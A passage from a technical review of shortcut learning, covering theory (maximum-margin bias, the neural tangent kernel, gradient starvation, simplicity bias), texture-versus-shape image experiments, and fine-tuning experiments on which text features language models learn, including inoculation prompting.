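| 21 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.64 | 1.95 | 3.69 |

The tone reaches 90% of its ceiling by time 1, but the model gets the conflict cases right only at time 21. Until then, training accuracy stays at 98%, and the falling loss would be the only sign of progress. To avoid overfitting, developers often stop training when held-out accuracy no longer improves, which here would produce a model that follows the tone.

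The crossing comes later when conflicts are rarer. If the cues conflict in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, it moves from a time of 21 to about 236. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after the crossing, the tone's weight relative to the record's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. In the shop, it would not fall to a tenth until t reached about one billion. A trained model can therefore get every conflict case right and still give the tone considerable weight.

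These problems all come from the tone's size. Nagarajan and colleagues also solve the case of two equally large cues, where the score on conflict cases at 98% agreement is ln(1 + 0.04t), which is positive from the start. A coarse cue takes the lead at the first step if a²(2p − 1) is greater than 1, where a is its size relative to the precise cue and p is the rate of agreement. At 98% agreement, the coarse cue needs to be only about 2% larger than the precise one.

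To test whether the frequency of conflicts has this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built image sets in which a coarse cue agreed with the label in exactly half the images. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates did not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged sets relied more on the coarse cue, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects.

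### When long training does not help

The shop's model has only two inputs, so it cannot memorize examples. Real inputs contain details that identify individual examples, and these details change the maximum-margin solution.

Suppose each request also carries an order number, which the model receives as a private input of size 20. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest set of weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 for the right answer. Its squared length is 0.23, compared with 1 for weights that use the record alone. The record contributes 0.23 to the score and the tone 0.71, and memorized order numbers supply the rest, mostly on the 20 conflict cases. The model classifies all 1,000 training requests correctly, but a new conflict case scores 0.23 − 0.71 = −0.48, and further training will not fix that. The tone outweighs the record on new conflict cases once the private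 inputs are larger than about 9.6.

Puli and colleagues' linear model, which followed a shortcut and fitted the exceptions with noise, is an example of this. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in real images, where classifying more examples from the precise features alone takes larger weights, presumably because larger samples include harder cases. A model can keep its weights smaller by using the coarse cue for the majority and fitting only the few conflict cases with the precise features. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the smaller the weights needed for the conflict cases, compared with those needed for the whole set, the more the maximum-margin solution must use the coarse cue.

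Long training is therefore a remedy only if the training data include cases where the cues conflict, and if using the precise cue is more efficient than memorizing those cases.

### The neural tangent kernel

To carry such results over to networks with many layers, theorists often use the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs x and x′ it is the dot product of two gradients, each showing how the network's output would respond to a small change in every weight:

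K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel K measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. In the two-cue linear model, the gradient is the input, (P, T), so K is the dot product of the two inputs. For two customers without a parcel, K is 1 + 9 = 10 if both are angry and 1 − 9 = −8 if one is angry and the other calm. Training the model to refund the angry customer therefore pushes it away from refunding the calm one, although both are owed the money.

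In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training. With squared-error loss, learning then splits into independent patterns of answers, called eigenfunctions. The error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

At 98% agreement, the shop's data have two such patterns. The first is mostly tone with some of the record mixed in, and its eigenvalue is 9.93. The second contrasts the record with the tone. Its eigenvalue is 0.071, so it takes about 140 times as long to learn. The model must learn the second pattern to get conflict cases right, but it learns this pattern slowly because the cues rarely differ, which leaves little variation to learn from.

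*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves a more general version for linear networks. The data fall into clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share a shortcut. When the cluster centres are of comparable size, directions that point towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner.

The larger cluster also keeps more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, a cluster containing a share π of the data ends up with weight π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. When σ² = 0.5, a shortcut cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and a cluster with the remaining 10% gets 0.17. As the clusters get tighter, both weights approach 1 and the imbalance disappears.

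Lim and colleagues then used photographs of birds and celebrities to measure how closely different labels aligned with the top eigenfunctions of a standard image classifier. The shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. But the researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the result shows that the theory fits known cases, not that anyone could have named the shortcut in advance.

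### When availability outweighs validity

Hermann and colleagues use the same kernel to study how availability trades off against validity. Their network is very wide and has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Each cue has an amplification a and a class separation μ, the distance in standard deviations from each class's average to the midpoint between the classes. Validity rises with μ. A cue that is right 98% of the time has a μ of 2.05, and one right 99.9% of the time has a μ of 3.09.

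By their theorem, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. If two cues are equally valid, that is the more available one. A cue that is right 98% of the time beats one that is right 99.9% of the time if it is at least about 1.5 times as large, since the ratio of their μ values is 3.09/2.05, or about 1.5. Availability can therefore outweigh validity, as it also did in the researchers' experiments. A cue that is always right would need an infinite μ, so the theorem doesn't apply to the shop's perfect record. The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias, not the number of conflict cases a network would get wrong.

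The same analysis finds no availability bias in linear networks, but this is compatible with the 1-to-9 result above. Hermann and colleagues measure sensitivity by how the shape of the prediction changes as a cue is rescaled. In their linear case the kernel has a single eigenfunction, so the shape cannot change and the measure is zero for both cues. Each cue's contribution to that eigenfunction still grows with the square of its size, as in the hand calculation.

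Their trained linear models were also nearly unbiased, because the two classes overlapped. No weights could classify every example correctly, so the loss had a definite minimum, which a linear model eventually reaches regardless of the sizes of the cues. In the shop's data, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the weights grow, so the path training takes matters much more. The claim that linear models are unbiased is therefore safe only for noisy data and long training.

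### Gradient starvation

A coarse cue can also slow the learning of a precise one. The factor 1/(1 + e^(y·score)) in the training step is close to zero for any example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently. Once the tone alone gives a request a score of 4 in the right direction, this factor is below 2% of its maximum, so the request does little to teach the model to use the record.

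In the two-cue model with the exponential loss and cues that always agree, the record's weight at time 100 is 0.69, whereas it would be 4.62 without the tone.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name for this. In the setup studied, every example of one class had a common feature, some also had a rarer one, and examples of the other class had neither. Either feature was enough to identify the class, but the network was not confident about an example that had only the rarer one. A redundant cue may therefore be learned too weakly to serve as a backup when the other cue is missing.

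*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a wide network trained with cross-entropy (the general form of the logistic loss) when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In a small demonstration, two curved groups of points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used only one of the two dimensions. Longer training and the usual regularization methods didn't change this.

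Their remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming so confident that learning stops. They tested it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. On the test images, the network scored 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. Both colour-trained networks scored 9.4% when given colour without any digit, which shows that the network trained with the penalty could still use the colour cue. But the penalty made it less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could determine the prediction when the two cues disagreed.

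Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so a developer who didn't know the shift might get worse results. Lim and colleagues show theoretically that as the penalty on a linear network becomes very strong, its relative weights approach those that squared error would give, which still favour the shortcut. They conclude that the tendency towards large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

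### Simplicity bias, and the case for it

In the cases so far, networks adopted the coarse cue because it was large or common, but they can also adopt it because it is simple. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions even when more complex ones fit as well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case. A single cut on one input coordinate classified about 95% of examples correctly. Several other coordinates could classify every example correctly, but only if a model divided each into seven bands. The networks relied only on the simple coordinate and got 95% on ordinary test data. The researchers searched widely over training settings and found none that helped. The bias lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra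 and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

But simplicity has no fixed connection with shortcuts. The intended rule is often simpler than the alternatives, which may require a model to recognize many separate quirks of the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this reply into a quantitative theory. They treat learning as compression, in which a learner given N examples picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

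cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example caused by the rule's errors

A more complicated rule can give a shorter total description of the data once there are enough examples. Suppose that describing the record rule takes 500 bits more than describing the tone rule, a figure invented for illustration. If the tone rule is right 98% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.14 bits per example, so the learner should switch to the record rule after roughly 500/0.14, or about 3,500 examples. If the tone rule were right 99.8% of the time, the learner should switch after about 24,000.

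The theory also predicts that a learner with enough data will adopt an intricate cue instead of the intended rule if that cue predicts the training labels better. The learner may then fail where the cue is unreliable. There can therefore be a middle range of data sizes that favours the intended rule, between the small datasets that lead to a crude shortcut and the large ones that lead to the intricate cue.

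Marty and colleagues tested this on digits that carried a simple colour cue and watermarks drawn from a bank of patterns that the network had to memorize. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The network relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate data sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the data grew.

The agreement is impressive, but the researchers estimated a rule's complexity from how many examples a network needed to learn it in isolation, so the theory predicts how networks choose between cues from how they learn each cue alone. That is useful to a tester, who could run the same measurement, but it doesn't explain why some cues are easier to learn. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. The actual networks switched between cues gradually and used mixtures of them near the switching points.

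I think the reply is right that simplicity bias predicts a shortcut only when the shortcut is the simpler rule, but whether it is simpler depends on the learner as well as the task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn afterwards, which could favour the intended rule in a model that already understands delivery records.

### What remains unproved for large models

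Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks so wide that the kernel stays constant during training. A network with a constant kernel doesn't develop new internal features, but large models do. A cue that is hard to extract at the start of training may therefore become easy to extract later, and the theorems don't account for this.

Theories that go beyond a constant kernel need other strong assumptions. Li and colleagues model training as a contest between examples that strengthen a shortcut subnetwork and examples that strengthen a core one. They derive that gradient descent on the full data set favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. Smaller batches did reduce shortcut bias in their experiments with coloured digits, but the derivation assumes that the two subnetworks already exist and are largely separate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations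 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also assumes separate parameters for core and spurious features, and it uses a constant kernel. Neither derivation applies if the same weights serve both cues, as they may in a large model.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Adam's first step moves both weights in the two-cue model by about the same amount, so the tone still contributes more at the start, but three times as much as the other cue instead of nine times.

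Pretraining may change the result altogether. Suppose the model begins with a weight of 3 on the record and none on the tone. Under the exponential loss, if the cues always agree, the tone's contribution overtakes the record's at a time of about 83. If they conflict in 2% of cases, the tone's contribution stops growing at 1.95 and never overtakes the record's. A few conflict cases can therefore preserve a good starting point much more easily than they can correct a bad one.

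For a large pretrained model, the theory offers hypotheses to test. Cues that are large, common or simple should have an early advantage, and that advantage should take a long time to undo when training examples in which the cues disagree are rare. No theorem yet predicts which of two cues a language model will adopt from a given set of training texts.

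## Controlled experiments with images and synthetic data

Researchers can test such hypotheses by building the training data themselves. They set how often each cue agrees with the right answer, train a model, and then test it on cases where the cues disagree. They can also make two training sets that differ in only one cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, uses the same 1,000 training questions in every training run and changes only the added cue between runs. Any difference in behaviour between runs then comes from the cue or from chance.

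### Texture against shape

The best-known conflict cases are pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another. They used only objects and textures that four standard image classifiers, trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, recognized correctly when each was shown separately. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The classifier ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three between 17.2% and 42.9%.

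This comparison shows a preference for texture but not its cause, because the researchers didn't control what ImageNet contains. In a second experiment, they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave shape answers 81% of the time. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training data.

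A network can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shape. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 10% of the repainted ones. Learning shape, the harder cue, also transferred better. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs by the same top-five measure, while the one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on repainted images.

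Later work has narrowed the claim about texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that style transfer can mix the two cues and make one of them hard to recognize. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers shuffled small patches of the image, which destroyed local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62%. A network can therefore follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend mostly on local shape in ordinary photographs.

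### Preferences among equally valid cues

In ImageNet, texture and shape may differ in validity as well as in availability. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed the difference in validity by making every cue predict the class perfectly in the training images. One class might contain only small red triangles, another only medium green squares, and a third only large blue ellipses. The test images included all the other combinations, such as a small blue square, whose size, colour and shape each indicate a different class. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% when the researchers label the test images by colour, and 33.3%, the chance level, when they label them by any other cue.

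The researchers trained three kinds of network on images with four such cues, colour, size, shape and orientation, using ten random starting points for each network. All three followed colour almost perfectly. Two were at chance on the other cues, while the third picked up a little of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Without colour, the networks relied on size. In photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. A classifier meant to predict age could therefore predict ethnicity instead if the two agreed in its training data.

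The networks preferred simpler cues to more complex ones. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This agrees with the theory of simplicity bias. Lim and colleagues also measured higher availability for shortcut labels than for true ones in two sets of altered digits.

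A network that already relies on a less favoured cue may continue to do so. Scimeca and colleagues took networks trained to rely on shape, size or orientation, changed their weights by random amounts, and trained them again on data in which all the cues agreed. The larger the changes, the more of these networks switched to colour. Networks that initially relied on colour returned to it even after large changes.

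Hermann and colleagues went further and made the more available cue, the shortcut, less predictive than the core cue. In one setting the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. Because both were noisy, an ideal classifier would use both. Given these accuracies and a correlation of 0.6 between the cues within each class, the best linear rule gives the core cue about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. The researchers measured a network's bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's. When they made the shortcut 64 times larger than the core cue, networks relied on it far more than the ideal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

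Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two cues. They made a cue more available by enlarging its shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 gave the circle too much weight, even if it was the less valid cue.

The researchers then used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's validity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background's validity rose, the network's accuracy improved on images where bird and background agreed and fell on conflict images, by much more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, masking parts of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on conflict images. These changes did not affect how often the background matched the bird, so they worked through availability alone.

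### A dose-response for validity

Park and colleagues varied validity in steps while keeping the cue equally visible. They laid a texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture. An image received its own class's texture with probability p, the match probability, and another class's texture otherwise. The texture gives no information about the class at p = 0.10 and always identifies it at p = 1.00.

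They tested each classifier on four views of the images:

- Matched images keep the link between object and texture.
- Conflict images combine an object from one class with the texture of another.
- Texture-suppressed images show the object with the texture removed or reduced.
- Object-suppressed images show the texture with only a faint, blurred trace of the object.

Conflict accuracy is the share of conflict images that a classifier labels by object, and texture choice is the share it labels by texture. The main experiment used frozen probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the output of a fixed network. The table gives averages over seven image representations, which are the outputs of six fixed networks and the raw pixels.

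| Measure | p = 0.10 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 | p = 1.00 | p = 1.00, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matched | 0.579 | 0.720 | 0.840 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| Accuracy, conflict | 0.569 | 0.552 | 0.508 | 0.449 | 0.114 | 0.056 |
| Texture choice, conflict | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.183 | 0.293 | 0.855 | 0.773 |
| Accuracy, texture suppressed | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.657 | 0.627 | 0.356 | 0.129 |
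| Texture choice, object suppressed | 0.107 | 0.239 | 0.358 | 0.480 | 0.837 | 0.981 |

At p = 0.10 the texture had practically no influence. The probes got 43% of the conflict images wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes, texture choice would be 0.048, almost exactly the observed value. At p = 1.00 nearly all the errors were choices of the texture's class. Accuracy on matched images rose steadily as p increased, so a developer who compared these classifiers on matched images alone would pick the one that does worst on conflict images.

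Conflict accuracy falls very unevenly as p rises. A straight line through the four conditions up to p = 0.75 falls by about 0.19 per unit of p, close to the slope that Park and colleagues report. Extended to p = 1.00, the line predicts a conflict accuracy of about 0.41, but the probes scored 0.114. The steep drop therefore occurs somewhere between 0.75, where a quarter of the training images are conflict cases, and 1.00, where none are. Park and colleagues tested no values in this range, which includes the 98% agreement in the refund shop's data.

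The probes trained at p = 1.00 had still learned something about the objects, since they recognized 35.6% of them without texture, compared with 11.4% when the texture conflicted with the object. The influence of texture also depended on whether the object was visible. At p = 0.50, texture choice was 0.183 when the cues conflicted and 0.358 when the object was suppressed, so a test that used only conflict images would understate how much the probe relies on texture when few other cues are available.

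When Park and colleagues made the texture overlay fainter, reducing its strength from 0.35 to 0.15, conflict accuracy at p = 1.00 rose from 0.114 to 0.282. But at every strength they tried, conflict accuracy was highest at p = 0.10 and lowest at p = 1.00. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that lowering the validity of colour as a guide to the label led networks to switch from colour to shape after fewer examples.

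### Why degrading an image doesn't help

Blurring the training images increased the network's reliance on texture (last column of the table). When Park and colleagues blurred the images but kept p at 1.00, conflict accuracy fell to 0.056, half of what it was with clear images.

The formula they use for the information that texture gives about the class explains why. With K classes it is, in bits,

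I = log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

For ten classes, this is 0 bits at p = 0.10, 0.74 at p = 0.50, 1.72 at p = 0.75 and 3.32 at p = 1.00. The formula does not include image quality, so a degraded texture that always matches the class is as valid as a clear one, unless the damage makes it unreadable. In this experiment, the damage seems to have degraded the object more than the texture. Probes trained on degraded images recognized 12.9% of objects without texture, barely above chance (10%).

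Lower overall skill doesn't explain the difference. One pretrained network, ViT-B/16, had almost the same matched accuracy with clear images at p = 0.50 (0.894) as with degraded images at p = 1.00 (0.891), but its conflict accuracy was 0.725 with the clear images and 0.037 with the degraded ones.

Cutting every training message in the shop example to its first line would be a similar mistake. The status code might disappear, but the customer's anger would usually still show, and it would agree with the delivery record as often as before. Adding calm messages from customers whose parcels never arrived, and angry ones from customers who received theirs, would reduce the tone's validity.

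### What later training overwrites

Frozen probes test only the last step of learning, because the underlying network never changes. Park and colleagues therefore also trained two kinds of network from scratch. They varied p in the first stage, then fine-tuned all the networks on images whose textures strongly predicted the class.

Before fine-tuning, networks from the p = 0.10 condition had a conflict accuracy of 0.305 and a texture choice of 0.068. After one epoch (a single pass through the shortcut-rich images), conflict accuracy fell to 0.047 and texture choice rose to 0.827. After 48 epochs, every network labelled every conflict image by its texture, regardless of its first-stage training.

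The weak starting point probably explains the speed. Gradient starvation can protect a cue that a model already uses confidently, but these networks had a conflict accuracy of 0.305, not far above chance (0.10). They still made many errors, which they could quickly remove by using the texture.

Overwriting was slower in an earlier experiment with textured digits. After one epoch of shortcut-rich fine-tuning, a small convolutional network that had started at p = 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633, and a small attention-based network had 0.954. The two results needn't conflict, because the digits are easier to recognize and an epoch on a small data set involves fewer updates. But they show that the number of epochs is not a general measure of how long the benefit of earlier training lasts.

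Developers usually train large models on broad data first and narrower data later, so the experiment raises a serious concern about how often the cues agree in the last stage's data. A model may pass a conflict test after pretraining but fail it after fine-tuning on data in which the coarse cue always agrees with the label. Developers therefore need to repeat the test after every stage and include conflict cases in the later data. Park and colleagues recommend controlling the validity of shortcuts throughout fine-tuning, but they did not test how few conflict cases would be enough. Their experiment used small image networks that had barely learned the precise cue, so it can't show how fast a large pretrained model would lose that cue.

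### When the precise cue is hard to compute

In most of these experiments, the coarse cue was large, bright or spread across the image. A cue can also be less available because it takes more computation to read. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studies this with a puzzle called k-parity. Each cue is a string of d bits. Only half of them matter, and the network isn't told which. The cue's value depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer, so a network gains nothing from learning part of the rule.

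This lets Paren set validity and availability separately. Making the cue wrong in a chosen share of examples lowers its validity. Lengthening the string lowers its availability, because the number of possible halves to search grows from 6 for a 4-bit string to 924 for a 12-bit one. One input can contain several cues, each in its own section.

Paren compared a small Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a simple feed-forward network, which passes the whole input through three layers. With a single, perfectly valid cue and 8,000 examples, both could learn strings of 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the feed-forward network could learn 22 bits, but the Transformer got worse in the same number of training steps. With 80,000 examples and an 18-bit cue, it scored 51% even on its training examples, about the same as guessing. This was because the Transformer learned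 slowly. It reached 20 bits when given 240,000 examples and a proportionally longer training run.

With noisy cues, the Transformer lost less accuracy than the feed-forward network as validity fell, but lost more as the strings got longer. The feed-forward network often memorized the noisy examples.

Paren fixed one cue at 8 bits and 85% validity, and varied the other from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% validity. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better cue rather than a shortcut in every combination, although the Transformer needed more training steps.

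The precise cue fared worse against several weak ones. Here Paren combined five short cues, each right 60% of the time, with one longer cue that was always right. A majority vote of five such cues, if they are independent, is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they generally failed to use the perfect cue when it was 10 bits or longer. To get from 68% to 99.9% without it, they must have memorized many examples, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

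When the weak cues had only 2 bits each, and so were easiest to learn, the networks did worse only once the perfect cue reached 14 bits, which doesn't fit a simple reading of availability. Shorter weak cues may leave less detail for memorizing individual examples, though Paren doesn't test this. When Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorizing, the feed-forward network improved in every setting, but the Transformer often did worse and in some cases learned almost nothing.

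The hardest data set had five cues in a strict order, from 4 bits and 60% validity to 12 bits and 100% validity. Each more complex cue was right on another 10% of the examples, which the simpler cues got wrong. No network came close to 100% on new examples. With 8,000 training examples, a small Transformer did best, at nearly 78%. A network could do slightly better by using only the third cue, which would give 80%. With more data, the feed-forward networks overtook the Transformers.

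These results don't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and its learning rate and regularization also differed. Paren presents the comparison as a way to bring out differences between the two networks, both of which are tiny beside current language models. It is safer to conclude that a network can follow a coarse cue over a precise one because training stops before it has learned the precise one, and that more varied data can make this more likely if the number of training steps stays the same.

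### Causes and frequencies

Controlled designs provide strong evidence about causes. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, texture choice changes with p. Hidden differences in the photographs cannot explain this trend, because the objects and overlays come from the same source in every condition. The evidence is a little weaker when one change affects several things at once. For instance, repainting ImageNet removed useful texture but also altered colours and edges.

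These experiments don't show how often real data contain such cues. Park and colleagues added their textures artificially, and Hermann and colleagues sampled their photographs to get the cue validities they wanted. Paren notes that k-parity data lack the long tail of rare cases found in most real data. A preference measured on one kind of image also may not carry over to another. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, while models for medical images depended more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

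Real data also contain cues that nobody has listed. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with faces, ethnicity, gender and age together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks had found at least one more cue. The refund shop would have the same problem placing its assistant on Park and colleagues' scale. It could count how often tone and delivery record agree in its past requests, but it could not do this for a cue nobody had thought of.

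## Controlled fine-tuning experiments with language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large and varied collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Pretraining already teaches the model to recognize languages, tones and topics, so fine-tuning may mostly determine which of these features it acts on. To study this, researchers write training texts in which two features always occur together, then test the model on texts that separate them.

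### One strength for each feature

An experiment from August 2026 set 37 features of text against each other. Each feature had two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and lying or accurate. In the test of language against code, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, so either feature alone predicted every training label. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted the passages by language.

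The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained each pair in both arrangements (in this example, also on Spanish prose against English code), for a total of 1,326 contests. They ran the contests both with full fine-tuning and with linear probes on the activations of an unchanged model.

The outcome of a contest is a margin, the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the two held-out combinations. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single strength s, much like a chess rating, so that

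margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Two test passages set emotional tone against lying. One was emotional but true, and a classifier sorted it by tone with log-odds of 10.4. The other was flat in tone and false in every sentence, and the classifier again sorted it by tone, with log-odds of 5.6. If these two passages are typical, the classifier favors emotional tone over lying by an average margin of 8.0, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. A similar pair of passages gave first-person voice a margin of 8.4 over lying. The ratings therefore predict that the classifier would favor first-person voice over emotional tone by only 0.4, which is close to a tie.

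The researchers tested the ratings by leaving out one pair at a time and predicting its winner from the others. These predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of triplets with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time.

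For probes, simple geometry explains most of this. Suppose the average activation of a passage is m ± a ± b, where the vectors a and b are the effects of the two features. The training classes then lie at m + a + b and m − a − b, and the probe points along a + b. A conflict passage at m + a − b gets the score

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

When the cues disagree, the model follows the feature that moves the activations further. A feature's influence is the square of its length. The refund shop's tone was three times as large as the record, so it had nine times the influence. No such formula covers fine-tuning, which makes the regularity there more surprising.

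The two methods also rank the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use only frozen probes, such as the main texture experiment by Park and colleagues.

Some of the strongest features were ones that affect the whole passage, such as its language or leetspeak (digits in place of letters). Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer might train a sycophancy detector on conversations in which the model flatters exactly the users who seek validation. The ratings suggest that the detector could easily learn to recognize those users instead of the flattery, and would then miss flattery of anyone else. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned all the safety-related features more readily during fine-tuning, but the gain was large only for harmfulness.

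Larger models still learn accidental correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three had learned, for instance, to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest overfitted most consistently, but the larger ones showed no clear improvement with size.

### Where the ratings fail

Reversing the correlation between two cues usually doesn't change which one a model learns, but it did in some fine-tuning experiments, so cue strength can't be the only factor. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed which cue the model learned when the cues were sycophancy and hedging. The researchers could not determine what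 causes these exceptions.

Fine-tuning gave unstable results when two features were closely matched. In about 40% of these runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. Making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, shifted the fine-tuning results by 3.7 on average, which flipped 58% of the near-ties but none of the decisive results. The same change shifted the probe results by only 0.22.

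Adding conflict cases labelled by the weaker feature helped more, and the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. This is compatible with the theory, in which rarer conflicts delay learning, if training makes a fixed number of passes over the data. In the refund shop's two-cue model, cutting conflicts from 2% to 0.2% made the crossing come about eleven times later. But a data set ten times as large also provides ten times as many training steps per pass, so 20 conflict cases would have about the same effect among 10,000 examples as among 1,000.

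The researchers also added one whole conflicting combination to the training data, such as Spanish prose with the label for prose, and tested the model on the other, English code. The model then got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically where the gap in strength was above about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

The researchers rate their work as slightly less rigorous than an interim update from a research training programme. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Their main concern is the quality of the passages, which language models wrote and checked. The rankings were similar in four other models, two of them from other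 families, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, but those models saw passages from the same source, so this doesn't resolve the concern.

### Naming the intended feature

Researchers can also tell a language model which cue to use. In the same experiment, they rewrote the classification prompt to name one feature, for example by asking how many specific figures a passage contained and telling the model to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models then followed the named feature more in the large majority of conditions, including most of those in which they had favored a competing feature. The instruction had little effect on features that were already strong, and models even followed leetspeak less when the prompt named it.

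The probes' results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction therefore seems to change how the model answers without changing how it represents the text. A probe that uses the average representation can't benefit from the instruction.

A plausible explanation for the effect on fine-tuning is that the instruction makes the model tend to answer by the intended feature before training begins. The model's errors would then be smaller from the first step, so training would strengthen the other feature less.

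### Naming the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model did both on unrelated questions too. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

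Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. To test this, they taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

If an instruction produces behaviour that training would otherwise have to build into the weights, a developer who uses an instruction to name the intended cue during training should keep it in use afterwards, because removing it might weaken that behaviour, as happened with the capitals.

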